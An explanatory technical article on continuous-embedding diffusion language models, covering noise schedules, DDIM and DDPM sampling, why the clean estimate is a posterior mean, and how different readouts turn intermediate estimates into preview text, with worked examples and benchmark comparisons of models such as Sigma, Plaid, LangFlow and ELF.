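# Predicted clean text at each step of continuous-embedding diffusion language models

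## How a language model removes noise from word embeddings

A diffusion language model writes text by starting from random noise and cleaning it up over many passes. Most chatbots are instead autoregressive, meaning they produce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, from left to right, and do not revise earlier tokens. A diffusion model works on a whole stretch of text at once, so it predicts every word, including the last, on every pass.

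Adding noise to an image means shifting every pixel by a small random amount. Words have no numeric values to shift, so diffusion language models usually use masking. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) explains masking as a game of filling in blanks: the model starts from a row of mask symbols, guesses the tokens behind them, keeps a few of the guesses and repeats. Continuous-embedding models instead replace each token with an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents it, and add noise to those numbers.

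At each step, the network in a continuous-embedding diffusion language model estimates the finished text. People could read this estimate to see what the model is about to write, for example to stop a harmful answer before it is finished. An autoregressive model doesn't produce a draft of the tokens it has yet to generate.

### Noising a four-word sentence

Take the sentence "The kettle is hot" and treat each word as one token. The model looks up each token in a table of embeddings. In Sigma, the NVIDIA model that Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models*, describe, the table has 131,072 rows of 16 numbers, each row scaled to length 1. Write x for the four clean embeddings. The forward process, which runs only in training, mixes them with noise:

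z_t = α_t x + σ_t ε

Here z_t is the noisy state, and ε is fresh Gaussian noise, drawn independently for every coordinate of every embedding. The scale factors α_t and σ_t depend on a time t between 0 and 1 and satisfy α_t² + σ_t² = 1, so increasing the noise scale reduces the embedding scale. The noisy state changes from almost entirely embeddings at t = 0 to almost entirely noise at t = 1, though some models count time the other way.

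The signal-to-noise ratio, SNR(t) = α_t²/σ_t², measures how far the mixing has gone. It compares only the two scale factors, so it makes the signal look stronger than it is. When σ_t = 0.8, the noise on a 16-number embedding has a typical length of about 3.2, while the embedding has shrunk to a length of 0.6. The noise schedule determines how fast the ratio falls with t, and several of these models learn it during training.

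In training, the network receives z_t and t and has to recover x. One run of the network is a denoiser call. Its output is the clean estimate x̂, a prediction of the noise-free embeddings at all positions. Sigma's main training loss is the squared distance between x̂ and x, weighted by how quickly the SNR changes at t.

Suppose, for illustration, that embeddings had two coordinates instead of 16, with "hot" at (0.6, 0.8), "cold" nearby at (0.8, 0.6) and "Tuesday" at (0.8, −0.6). Let α_t = 0.6 and σ_t = 0.8, an SNR of 0.56. If the fourth word is "hot" and the noise there is (0.5, −1.0), the noisy vector is (0.76, −0.32), which is closest to "Tuesday". But the network also uses the other three positions, and "Tuesday" is unlikely in a sentence about a kettle. Suppose it gives "hot" a probability of 70% and "cold" 30%. Models such as Sigma average the embeddings in those proportions to form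 the clean estimate, which here is (0.66, 0.74), closest to "hot".

Two different sequences of vectors exist at the same step, and either can be decoded into words. The sampler, the procedure that generates text, carries a deliberately noisy state from step to step. The network also outputs a clean estimate, computed afresh at every call. This estimate has no noise mixed into it, though it may be a blend of several words. A preview is the text decoded from the clean estimate before sampling has ended. In the kettle example, the preview ends in "hot" while the noisy state ends in "Tuesday", so printed "intermediate text" is hard to interpret without knowing which sequence it came from.

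### Taking a step

When the model generates text, the sampler starts from pure noise, z_1, because there is no x to add noise to. At each step, it calls the network on the current state z_t and uses the clean estimate to compute a slightly cleaner state z_s at an earlier time s < t. It then repeats the step from z_s. Two rules for getting from z_t to z_s are standard.

The deterministic rule, DDIM (for denoising diffusion implicit model), solves the forward equation for the noise that the estimate implies, then mixes the same two ingredients again at the lower noise level:

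ε̂ = (z_t − α_t x̂)/σ_t

z_s = α_s x̂ + σ_s ε̂

The calculation of the new noisy vector uses the clean estimate twice, once as the supposed text and once to work out the implied noise. In the kettle example, with α_s = 0.8 and σ_s = 0.6, the implied noise is about (0.46, −0.96), close to the noise actually drawn, and the new noisy vector is (0.80, 0.02). The nearest word to this vector is now "cold", although the clean estimate used to calculate it still decodes to "hot".

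The random rule, DDPM (denoising diffusion probabilistic model), draws z_s from the distribution it would have if x̂ were the true text. In the form that Sigma's sampling algorithm uses,

z_s = (1 − κ)(α_s/α_t) z_t + κ α_s x̂ + √κ σ_s ε′, where κ = 1 − SNR(t)/SNR(s)

and ε′ is new noise. In the example κ is 0.68, so the new vector is 0.42 times the old noisy vector plus 0.55 times the clean estimate, plus noise with a standard deviation of about 0.5 in each coordinate. DDIM, rearranged into the same shape, gives the old vector a weight of 0.75 and the estimate only 0.35. That ordering holds in general. DDPM weights the current estimate more heavily than DDIM by a factor of 1 + √(SNR(t)/SNR(s)), which approaches 2 as the steps get small. It throws away part of the old noise and relies more on what the network has just predicted.

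The sampler in *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation* (Li, Thickstun and colleagues, 2022) discards the old noisy state, scales the clean estimate by α_s and adds new noise, so earlier steps affect later ones only through that estimate. In DDIM and DDPM, each step moves the existing state only part of the way toward the current estimate, and a later estimate can move it in a different direction.

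Most of these models also use self-conditioning, in which the network receives its previous clean estimate as an extra input alongside the new noisy state. During generation, this requires no additional denoiser call because the sampler already has the estimate.

After the last step, Sigma's sampler calls the network once more, at t = 0, and takes the most probable token at each position, so a run of 256 steps takes 257 calls. Like a preview, the finished text comes from the network's output, but the call is made at a different noise level.

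### The models

Diffusion-LM (Li et al., 2022) started this line of work. It was designed to control the text a model generates. At each step, a classifier's gradients moved the noisy state toward a requirement such as a given parse tree. On six control tasks, this method almost doubled the success rate of earlier techniques that steer a frozen model. The network at first predicted the average of the next, slightly cleaner state, and its final vectors often didn't match any single word. Training it to predict the clean embeddings directly, at every noise level, made the final vectors match single words much more reliably.

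Diffusion-LM was hard to compare with autoregressive models because it did not aim to maximize likelihood, the standard measure of how well a language model predicts real text. Gulrajani and Hashimoto (2023), in *Likelihood-Based Diffusion Language Models*, trained their model, Plaid, on a bound on the likelihood and learned the embeddings along with the network. Learning the embeddings mattered more than any other component they tested. Without it, the loss on held-out text rose from 3.89 to 4.54, while halving the compute raised it only to 4.01. Their largest model, Plaid 1B, predicted text better than GPT-2 124M on six benchmarks, but it has about eight times as many parameters. They estimated that Plaid needed 64 times the compute of an autoregressive model to reach the same loss, and researchers have often cited that figure as a reason not to pursue continuous diffusion.

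RePlaid is Plaid rebuilt on the network architecture that current masked models use. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a compute gap of 20 times for RePlaid, compared with 14 for masked diffusion and 22 for Duo, a model that corrupts text by swapping in random tokens. Without self-conditioning, RePlaid's gap is 27. The drop from 64 to 20 is only partly due to improvements in the model, because the two studies used different data and training protocols. The 2026 figures can be compared with each other more reliably, since the team trained all the models under one protocol.

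*LangFlow* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains the network as a classifier that outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The loss is the ordinary cross-entropy of language modelling, and the clean estimate is the average of the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. Sampling is deterministic. A model trained on the OpenWebText collection reaches a generative perplexity (how surprising a second language model finds the samples; lower is better) of 36.5, better than every discrete diffusion model in the comparison. Generative perplexity does not measure how well LangFlow predicts real text. Yang and colleagues evaluated its released weights with RePlaid's likelihood bound and got a perplexity of 32.2 on OpenWebText, worse than RePlaid's 22.1.

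The other models give "bank" the same embedding wherever it occurs, but *ELF* (Hu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses vectors that depend on the surrounding words. It passes the training text through a pretrained encoder, T5, which produces 768-number vectors, so the "bank" of a river and the "bank" with a vault get different targets. ELF uses the encoder only during training. Its network predicts clean vectors at every step and switches to a decoding mode, which turns vectors into words, only in the final call. An observer who wants to preview the text has to apply the decoding mode earlier, at noise levels where the model was not trained to use it.

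Sigma, released in October 2026 in versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, scaled the Plaid recipe up to the size of useful assistants. Yang and colleagues started from the weights of an autoregressive model and trained it on about 300 billion more tokens, keeping the autoregressive loss alongside the diffusion loss. Sigma finishes each block of 32 tokens before it starts the next, so a preview of its clean estimate can show only the current block, perhaps two dozen words.

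### Against masked diffusion

Masked and other discrete models still dominate diffusion language modelling, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. But RePlaid, the best continuous model, roughly matches them on likelihood. Its perplexity bound on OpenWebText is 22.1, compared with 23.1 for the standard masked model trained for the same number of steps. Two masked variants, helped by learning-rate decay during training, reached 22.1 and 21.8. All these diffusion models trail an autoregressive transformer, which scored 17.5, by a similar margin.

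The best evidence on practical tasks comes from comparing Sigma with Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion, a masked model also from NVIDIA, with the same backbone and pretraining data. The masked model can also run autoregressively, which gives a third set of results to compare. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on six mathematics and coding benchmarks before instruction tuning, and on ten broader benchmarks afterwards.

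| Model size and stage | Sigma, 256 DDPM steps per block | Sigma, 32 DDIM steps per block | Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion, masked diffusion | Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion, autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before tuning | 65.55 | 63.40 | 64.74 | 64.85 |
| 8B, before tuning | 71.16 | 70.18 | 70.22 | 69.73 |
| 3B, after tuning | 53.31 | 52.30 | 52.89 | 55.47 |
| 8B, after tuning | 59.14 | 57.90 | 59.92 | 63.61 |

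Before tuning, Sigma leads the masked model overall by less than a point at each size. At 8B, Sigma is ahead on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (88.57 against 87.26), and on HumanEval, where the model completes Python functions (65.12 against 62.80). It is behind on MBPP, which asks for short programs (65.74 against 67.00). Sigma gets these scores with 256 steps per block of 32 tokens, or eight denoiser calls per token, while an autoregressive model needs one call per token. At 32 steps per block, Sigma falls behind the masked model at 3B and ties with it at 8B. A distilled version, trained to produce similar text in far fewer steps, matches the 256-step scores on GSM8K and HumanEval with eight calls per block.

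After instruction tuning the two are about even, with Sigma slightly ahead at 3B and slightly behind at 8B. The Sigma paper's abstract is more favorable, claiming that the tuned model outperforms its masked and autoregressive rivals on hard reasoning tests such as MATH-500 and the AIME mathematics competition. That is true by a wide margin against older masked models such as LLaDA and Dream. But at 8B, Sigma scored 78.40 on MATH-500 against 84.60 for Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion, and it also lost on both years of AIME. At 3B it won only on AIME 2025. NVIDIA's project page, *Nemotron-Labs-Sigma* (Yang, Guo and colleagues), and an outside survey, *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), more fairly describe Sigma as "competitive". The table shows a larger gap with autoregressive decoding, which after tuning beats both kinds of diffusion by more than two points at 3B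 and by about four at 8B.

Also in October 2026, Chavan, Lee and colleagues presented Lafa, another embedding-space model of Sigma's size, in *Large Flow Language Models*. Lafa adapts Alibaba's Qwen models at 7 and 8 billion parameters with fewer than 30 billion training tokens, about a tenth of what Sigma used. They found that its diffusion-style decoding matched or beat autoregressive quality on instruction following, mathematics and coding. In Lafa's fastest mode, however, the denoiser only drafts a block, and the same network then checks the draft from left to right.

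## What the clean estimate represents

In the kettle example, the last word in the noisy state could have been "hot" or "cold", and the clean estimate was a vector between the two. This happens because the network is trained to minimize squared error, which it does best by returning the average of all the texts that could have produced the noisy state, and an average of several texts is usually not a text.

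### Squared error and the posterior mean

Hold one noisy state z_t fixed. Many clean texts could have produced it, some with much higher probability than others. Write m for the posterior mean, E[x | z_t], which is the average of their embeddings weighted by their probability given z_t. If the network outputs f, its expected squared error is

E[‖x − f‖² | z_t] = E[‖x − m‖² | z_t] + ‖m − f‖²

This follows from writing x − f as (x − m) + (m − f) and expanding the square. The cross term vanishes because x − m averages to zero. The first term on the right does not depend on f, so no network can reduce it, and the second is zero only when f = m. Sigma weights the loss differently at different noise levels, but this does not change the ideal output at each level.

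Written out over texts, the posterior mean is

m = Σ_w P(w | z_t) x(w), where P(w | z_t) ∝ P(w) exp(−‖z_t − α_t x(w)‖² / 2σ_t²)

Here w runs over every possible text, and x(w) is its sequence of embeddings. *Scaling and Distilling Text Embeddings for Better Diffusibility* (2026) gives the ideal denoiser as a weighted sum of this kind. A text gets a large weight if it is common in the training data and its embeddings, shrunk by α_t, lie close to the noisy state. When the noise is weak, one text has almost all the weight and the mean is approximately its embeddings, but strong noise spreads the weight over a huge number of texts.

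The sum simplifies if each token has a single embedding. Every text with "hot" in fourth place contributes the same vector there, so their weights add up to the total probability that the fourth token is "hot". At position i,

m_i = Σ_v P(token i is v | z_t) e_v

where v runs over the vocabulary and e_v is the embedding of v. An ideal network therefore needs only the token probabilities at each position.

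### How the models compute it

Gulrajani and Hashimoto built this formula into Plaid. The network outputs a score for every token at every position, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the clean estimate is the average of the embeddings weighted by those probabilities. They did this because the ideal output at low noise is an exact embedding, and a network that outputs vectors directly wastes capacity memorizing the whole embedding table to high precision. Without this construction, the loss on held-out text rose from 3.89 to 4.25, the second-largest deterioration in their tests.

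Plaid splits each token's probability into two factors. The first measures how well the token's embedding fits the noisy vector at its own position, and the second measures how well the token fits the noisy vectors at all other positions. Plaid computes the first exactly, from the formula for Gaussian noise, and uses the network only for the second. When all embeddings have the same length, the first factor is proportional to exp(α_t z·e_v / σ_t²), where z is the noisy vector at that position. In the kettle example, this factor is about 1.8 times as large for "Tuesday" as for "hot". For the final probabilities to be 70% for "hot" and 30% for "cold", the second factor must be about 2.9 times as large for "hot" as for "cold", and almost zero for "Tuesday".

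The network that Li and colleagues trained for Diffusion-LM outputs the vector directly, without such a step. Its ideal output is the same posterior mean, because the loss is still squared error. A probability-weighted average of the embeddings always lies in their convex hull (the smallest convex region that contains them all), as *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (Jiang, Zang and Yu, 2026) notes. Diffusion-LM's output is not restricted to such averages, so an imperfect network's estimate can fall outside the hull.

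ELF also predicts vectors directly. Hu and colleagues found that this worked at every embedding width they tried, from 512 to 1,024 numbers, while networks trained to predict the noise collapsed at all of those widths. ELF's vectors depend on the surrounding words, so two texts with "hot" in fourth place don't share a vector there, and the position-by-position formula fails. ELF's ideal estimate is still an average over texts, but it doesn't come with token probabilities, which have to come from the decoding mode.

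Cross-entropy training reaches the same mean by another route. Dieleman, Sartran and colleagues (2022), in *Continuous diffusion for categorical data*, introduced a framework called CDCD, which trains the denoiser as a classifier. The loss at each position is −log p̂(v), where v is the true token and p̂ the network's probabilities. Averaged over the texts that could lie behind z_t, it equals

KL(P ‖ p̂) + H(P)

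where P stands for the true token probabilities given z_t. The entropy H(P) is uncertainty that the noisy state leaves open and no network can remove. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures the mismatch between P and p̂ and is zero only when they are equal. So the ideal classifier outputs the true probabilities, and averaging the embeddings with them gives the posterior mean.

LangFlow uses the same argument. *Designing Transformers for Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds that the argument requires a fixed embedding table and a network with enough capacity. Chen and colleagues argue that LangFlow gets close to this ideal early in training, because its loss at each noise level hardly changes afterwards. This supports their claim but doesn't prove it, since the loss would also level off if the network stopped improving while still short of the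 ideal.

Cross-entropy and squared error share an ideal estimate, but only cross-entropy has a single best set of probabilities. Squared error constrains only the averaged vector, and Jiang and colleagues point out that different probabilities can give the same vector once the vocabulary size exceeds the embedding dimension by more than one. Sigma's vocabulary is far above that limit. Plaid's loss includes a term that fixes the probabilities themselves, but it applies only at the lowest noise level. At higher levels, where previews are most interesting, Plaid's probabilities could in principle be wrong while their average is right.

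Jiang and colleagues tried to close this gap by applying squared error to the probabilities. Starting from LangFlow's weights, they reached a generative perplexity of 34.87 on OpenWebText, better than continuing to train with cross-entropy or with squared error on the vectors. Generative perplexity measures the quality of finished samples, so this result doesn't show whether the intermediate probabilities became more accurate.

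*DSL-LLaDA* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, to Gaussian noise with only 1,000 further training steps. At each position, the sampler keeps the 512 most likely tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to one and takes the weighted average of their embeddings. This average is very close to the posterior mean when those tokens have nearly all the probability. At high noise, rarer tokens may together have a large share of the probability, and dropping them shifts the estimate towards common words.

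The description above applies to networks trained to denoise. Distilled student models, such as those in *Distribution Matching Distillation for Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (Le Van Kiem, Simsekli and colleagues, 2026), are trained to match the distribution of finished texts, so their clean estimate need not be an average.

### The preview that cannot come true

Suppose that only three texts remain possible at some step: "hot tea" with probability 0.4, "iced coffee" with 0.3 and "cold coffee" with 0.3. The most likely first word is "hot", with probability 0.4, and the most likely second word is "coffee", with probability 0.6. Taking the most likely word at each position gives the predicted text "hot coffee", which has probability zero.

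The network in this example is ideal, and each word is the best guess for its position. The problem comes from combining these guesses into one text.

| Preview | Probability that the whole text is right | Expected number of right words |
|---|---|---|
| hot tea | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| iced coffee | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| cold coffee | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| hot coffee | 0 | 1.0 |

"Hot coffee" always gets exactly one word right, which is a higher average than any text that could actually appear would get.

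Each word in a preview is therefore best read as a separate guess for its own position. The relationships between words, such as which adjective goes with which noun or whether a "not" belongs to a verb, are much less reliable because the decoding never compared whole phrases. A preview that looks fluent can still combine parts of two incompatible answers.

Total correlation measures the dependence between positions that this way of decoding ignores. It is the sum of the entropies of the individual positions minus the entropy of the whole text. Here the first word has an entropy of 1.57 bits, the second 0.97 and the pair 1.57, so the total correlation is 0.97 bits. This equals the second word's entire entropy because the first word determines the second. *CoDAR* (2026) uses total correlation to explain why a readout that treats each position separately is brittle even on the final vectors.

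*Flow Map Language Models* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a weakness of discrete diffusion with a similar example, in which separate choices from "new york" and "san diego" can produce "san york". A masked model that fills in both positions in one step draws the two words independently and keeps them. In the drinks example, it would produce an impossible pair 48% of the time. *CRoCoDiL* (2026) describes the same failure in masked models with "cat" and "meows", and adds that an incoherent guess biases the next steps towards inconsistent text.

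A continuous sampler can avoid this mistake, even though its previews contain it, because it does not pick words until the end. Before then, it uses the clean estimate only to set a direction. The update rules are linear in that estimate, so a step towards the average of "hot tea", "iced coffee" and "cold coffee" is the average of the steps towards each phrase. Lee and colleagues show that the token probabilities at each position are enough to compute the exact direction of the deterministic process. An incoherent preview therefore does not indicate that sampling has gone wrong. The error can reach the finished text only if large steps make the path inaccurate or if more than one phrase is still plausible when the sampler picks its tokens.

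As the noise falls, evidence about one word can also help determine the others. Suppose the next noisy state contains new evidence at the second position that favors "tea" over "coffee" by 3 to 1. The weights of the three texts change from 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to 1.2, 0.3 and 0.3, which puts "hot tea" at 67%. The probability of "hot" therefore rises from 40% to 67% without any new evidence at its own position. The network outputs a separate prediction for each position, but it can capture this dependence between words because each prediction depends on the whole noisy sequence.

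The sampler also affects what the probabilities mean. With an ideal network and very small steps, DDPM's random sampling would turn this state into "hot tea" in 40% of runs, and the estimate would change from step to step with no predictable direction. *Unlocking Continuous Diffusion Language Models via Discrete Stochastic Localization* (2026) states this formally for its own random process, where the posterior mean is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current one. Trained models may be less well calibrated than the ideal network.

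DDIM adds no new noise, so the current state already determines the final text. The clean estimate is still an average over every text that could have produced that state, so it can leave the final text unclear.

The averaging also depends on the loss, since predicting each position separately is not enough to cause it. *Alpha Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows that with token-by-token cross-entropy, the best separate predictions are the averaged probabilities, but that a loss on whole sequences can make it best to put all the probability on one likely sequence. A network trained that way could output "hot tea" with certainty. This preview would be more coherent but would not show the 60% chance of coffee.

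### At pure noise

At t = 1 the noisy state contains no information about the text, so the posterior is the overall distribution of text. Without a prompt, the ideal estimate at each position is the average of the token embeddings, weighted by how often each token occurs in the training data. The most likely token is the most common one, so a preview of English text might be a row of "the" or of commas. Dieleman and colleagues describe predicting from token frequencies as the best strategy at very high noise.

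Du and Ma (2026), in *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, decoded the clean estimates of a small ELF model generating text without a prompt in 32 steps. At the first step, the decoder's entropy was 6.18 nats, equivalent to a choice among about 480 equally likely tokens, and only 1.0% of the decoded tokens matched the final text. Part of that uncertainty may come from using the decoding mode so early.

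With a prompt, the estimate is an average over the texts that could follow it. DSL-LLaDA keeps the prompt's embeddings clean and adds noise only to the response, so the denoiser has the full prompt as input from its first call. The average still covers a very wide range of texts for an open request such as "Write a story", but for "What is the capital of France? Answer in one word", a good model's estimate would decode to "Paris" before the sampler had removed any noise. In Sigma, the finished blocks condition the next block as a prompt does.

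Pure noise is independent of the text, so for a given prompt an ideal network would return the same first estimate for every random seed. A correct first estimate shows that the prompt leaves little choice about the text, and gives no information about the particular run. Any test of how early the estimates become accurate needs the first one as a baseline, because otherwise accuracy that comes from the prompt alone will look like a result of denoising.

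Yu and colleagues saw a related difference in finished texts. DSL-LLaDA's outputs were degenerate for 24% of creative prompts but at most 4% of summarization tasks. They attribute the lower rate to the source document, which keeps the positions from all converging on very common tokens. That fits the idea that a weak prompt starts the sampler from a bland average, though the two kinds of task differ in other ways.

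Averaging by position can also hide content that is certain to appear. Suppose every likely answer mentions "tea", but it is the third word in a quarter of them, the fifth in another quarter, the eighth in another, and the ninth in the rest. If another word has a probability of 30% at each of those positions, the preview will not contain "tea". Someone searching previews for a dangerous word could miss it in the same way while the wording of the sentence around it is still uncertain.

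How long the estimate remains an average depends on the embeddings. Chen and colleagues found that LangFlow's loss on short news sentences was nearly zero wherever the SNR was above 0.0625. At that ratio, the embedding's scale is 0.24 and the noise's is 0.97, yet the network can usually identify every token. Dieleman and colleagues note that the same amount of noise erases more information when an embedding has fewer dimensions, so this threshold does not apply to models with small embeddings like Sigma's. The threshold was also measured on real sentences with noise added, whereas during generation the network works on states that it helped to produce, which may be less typical.

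### What the vector and the top word lose

The token probabilities already leave out how the words depend on each other, and averaging the embeddings by those probabilities loses more information. In the kettle example, the clean estimate was (0.66, 0.74), built from 70% "hot" and 30% "cold". If the vocabulary also included "warm", with an embedding at (0.71, 0.71) between those two, the estimate would be closest to "warm" even if the network gave that word no probability. A readout that picks the nearest embedding would then print "warm", while one that picks the most probable word would print "hot".

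The vector's length partly reflects uncertainty. Sigma's embeddings all have length 1, and an average of embeddings that point in different directions is shorter. An even split between "hot" and "Tuesday" has a length of 0.71, but an even split between "hot" and "cold" has a length of 0.99, almost the same as when one word is certain. Length therefore indicates uncertainty only between words whose embeddings are far apart.

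Lee and colleagues' own model avoids this loss by giving each token a one-hot embedding, a vector as long as the vocabulary with a single 1 in it. The average of such vectors is the list of token probabilities. However, every position then needs a vector with tens of thousands of entries.

Keeping only the top word discards the most information. "Hot" looks the same in a preview whether its probability is 40% or 99%, and "tea" does not appear despite its 40% probability. With the full probabilities, a reader can tell 40% from 99% and can add up words with similar meanings, which can make the general meaning clearer than in the preview. In the drinks example, the preview reads "hot", but "iced" and "cold" have a combined probability of 60%, so the drink is more likely to be cold. The probabilities still do not show that a hot drink would have to be tea.

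## Turning a clean estimate into words

A readout turns the vectors of a clean estimate into tokens. Several readouts give similar text at the end of sampling, but halfway through the same run they can give quite different text. Du and Ma decoded ELF's clean estimates by looking up the closest entry in a table of token embeddings. The result agreed with ELF's own decoder on almost no tokens at the first step, about 61% halfway and 93% at the end.

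### The nearest embedding

The simplest readout takes the vector at one position and prints the token whose embedding lies closest to it. It needs only the embedding table, and it ignores every other position. Write x̂ for the estimate at that position. Its squared distance to the embedding of token v is

‖x̂ − e_v‖² = ‖x̂‖² − 2 x̂·e_v + ‖e_v‖²

The first term is the same for every token. In a model like Sigma, whose embeddings all have length 1, the last term is the same too, so the closest token is the one with the largest dot product x̂·e_v. If x̂ is an average of embeddings with probabilities P(u), then

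x̂·e_v = Σ_u P(u) e_u·e_v

For vectors of length 1, e_u·e_v is the cosine similarity of the two tokens. The lookup therefore finds the token that is most similar, on average, to the plausible tokens, and this token may not be plausible itself. In the kettle example, "hot" scores 0.988 and "warm" scores 0.990, so the lookup picks "warm" even though its probability is zero.

With more candidates the effect can be much larger. Suppose a sentence begins "Next year the company is moving to", and ten city names are equally likely, with embeddings at right angles to each other. Each name scores 0.1. If the word "city" has a modest similarity of 0.3 to each name, it scores 0.3 and ranks first, although "moving to city" is not plausible text. The model does not predict "city", though the word might help someone reading the preview for its topic.

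Li and colleagues plotted Diffusion-LM's learned embeddings and found that words with the same part of speech tend to cluster. An intruding word is therefore likely to share a part of speech with the words it displaces, so the preview can still read smoothly.

When embeddings differ in length, the last term of the distance also matters. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier finding that common words tend to have shorter embeddings. An average of many word embeddings is a short vector, so its dot products are all small and the lookup favours tokens with short embeddings, which are usually common ones. Ranking by the dot product alone favours long embeddings instead, and cosine similarity ignores length. On ELF's final states, Du and Ma found that cosine lookup matched 93.41% of the decoder's choices, the dot product 81.67% and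 ordinary distance 3.44%. Ordinary distance's low score may come largely from a mismatch of scale, since ELF rescales T5's output vectors while the table holds T5's original token embeddings.

Training also affects how far apart the embeddings lie. *Diffusion Models for Non-autoregressive Text Generation* (2023) describes how a model that learns its embeddings through squared error alone can lower the loss by moving them all close together. Even a small error in the estimate could then change the word. *A Survey of Diffusion Models in Natural Language Processing* (2023) credits the Difformer model with one remedy, the anchor loss, an extra log-likelihood term that spreads the embeddings out. The cross-entropy loss used by Dieleman and colleagues already rewards the model for keeping the true embedding distinct from the others, so they needed no extra term and only had to keep the embeddings'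 lengths constant.

### Why a small error can give the wrong word

The embeddings of "hot" and "cold" are 0.28 apart, so the boundary between them is 0.14 from each. If the correct word is "hot", an error of 0.15 towards "cold" changes the decoded word, but an error of 0.6 in the opposite direction does not, even though its squared error is 16 times as large. Squared error measures only the size of an error, while the decoded word also depends on the error's direction and the distance to the nearest other word.

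Du and Ma showed this with ELF's decoder. They took clean vectors for real text and rounded every coordinate to one of three values, which left only 62.3% of the decoder's choices unchanged. When they changed the direction of each vector's rounding error but kept its size, 99.9% of the choices stayed the same.

A low average error over a whole text is even weaker evidence that every word is correct. One vector can be on the wrong side of a boundary between words without noticeably raising the average, and the affected word may be "not" or a digit in a dose.

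### Learned scores and token probabilities

Li and colleagues trained a rounding layer together with Diffusion-LM's network. The layer takes the vector at one position, computes a score for each token and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. Its training input is the true word's embedding plus a little Gaussian noise. If that noise has standard deviation s, the ideal probabilities are

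P(v | x) ∝ P(v) exp(−‖x − e_v‖² / 2s²)

This is nearest-embedding lookup with an adjustment for how common each word is. It works well when the vector is a slightly inaccurate version of one word's embedding. Halfway through sampling, however, a clean estimate is a blend of several words, and the layer's probabilities are misleading. In the kettle example, the network gives "hot" a probability of 70%. If the vocabulary excludes "warm", and "hot" and "cold" are equally common, the rounding layer with s = 0.05 gives "hot" a probability of 99.8%, so the preview shows the right word but overstates its probability.

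Li and colleagues suggest that Diffusion-LM's final vectors at first failed to match single words because the original loss put too little weight on such a match, which it required only in the terms with almost no noise. They changed the loss and also rounded the estimate to the nearest embeddings during sampling, a step they call clamping.

Plaid and LangFlow don't need a rounding step, because a preview can use their token probabilities directly. The network computes these probabilities from the whole noisy sequence, and the preview needs no extra denoiser call. "Warm" can appear only if the network gives it the highest probability, but the failure that produced "hot coffee" can still occur.

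These probabilities depend much more on the network's use of context early in sampling than late, when they mostly repeat information already in the noisy vector. LangFlow adds the term (α_t/σ_t²) z·e_v to the network's score for token v, where z is the noisy vector at that position. This is the same own-position factor that Plaid computes exactly. Its weight is 0.94 at the noise level of the kettle example and about 100 when σ_t has fallen to 0.1. Du and Ma separated the two parts at the end of sampling, using a LangFlow model trained on short news sentences. Looking up the state in LangFlow's embedding table reproduced 89.69% of the final choices, while the network's part alone reproduced 55.86%.

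### Decoders that use the whole sequence

In ELF's decoding mode, Hu and colleagues run the full network on the whole sequence of vectors. The network produces a new vector at every position and multiplies each one by a learned matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring token becomes the output at that position.

Hu and colleagues trained this mode on corrupted embeddings of real text. Without corruption the task would be nearly trivial, because the state at the end of sampling is supposed to equal the embeddings. Du and Ma retrained small versions to see how much the corruption matters. A decoder trained only on clean vectors recovered 95.1% of tokens from clean input, but kept less than half of that accuracy when the input was 60% embedding and 40% noise. A decoder trained with noise kept 94.4% of its accuracy.

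This tolerance applies to random noise around a single text, but an early clean estimate is a blend of many texts, and ELF's training does not guarantee how the decoding mode will treat a blend. Each preview also requires another run of the network. In a small timing test, Du and Ma found that decoding at each of 64 steps raised sampling time from 25.3 to 45.5 seconds.

*CoDAR* goes further and adds a separate autoregressive Transformer as the decoder. It writes the text from left to right, and at each position its input is the complete estimate together with the words it has already chosen:

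p(y | x̂) = Π_i p(y_i | y_1, …, y_{i−1}, x̂)

Here x̂ stands for the estimate at all positions. The case for this design rests on a calculation of how much a simpler readout must lose. Let Y be the text and X the estimate. Compared with the best possible decoder, the best readout that handles each vector alone has an extra expected loss of

Σ_i H(Y_i | X_i) − H(Y | X) = TC(Y | X) + Σ_i [H(Y_i | X_i) − H(Y_i | X)]

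TC is the total correlation that remains when the whole estimate is known. The last sum is the loss from ignoring the vectors at other positions. Nearest-embedding lookup and Diffusion-LM's rounding incur both losses. Plaid's probabilities and ELF's decoding mode can avoid the second loss, since the network's input covers all positions, but they still choose each word separately, which loses 0.97 bits in the drinks example. Only CoDAR's decoder can in principle avoid both losses, because it chooses the second word after fixing the first.

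*CoDAR* tests this by training two decoders to recover tokens from hidden vectors. A linear classifier that handled each position separately recovered 15.4% of tokens from 64-number vectors and 29.7% from 768-number vectors. An autoregressive decoder, which also uses the preceding words, recovered 84.1% and 91.5%. The vectors may not account for all of this improvement, because a good language model can guess many next words from the preceding ones alone. Running the same decoder without the vectors would have measured this effect, but the paper doesn't include that baseline.

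### What a linear map misses

Linear readouts look far better in Du and Ma's main experiment. They generated text with ELF, recorded the final states and the tokens that ELF's decoder chose, and fitted an affine map to predict those tokens from the states. The map multiplies the vector at each position by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed offset, which gives one score per token. It has no access to neighboring vectors.

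Maps fitted on 16,384 generated sequences matched 97.17% of the decoder's choices on 512 new sequences, averaged over three fits. Maps fitted on only 1,024 sequences matched 96.32%. Du and Ma repeated the experiment on AURORA-LM, a separately developed model with its own text autoencoder. AURORA-LM's decoder passes the vectors through six contextual layers, and new affine maps matched 95.74% of its choices.

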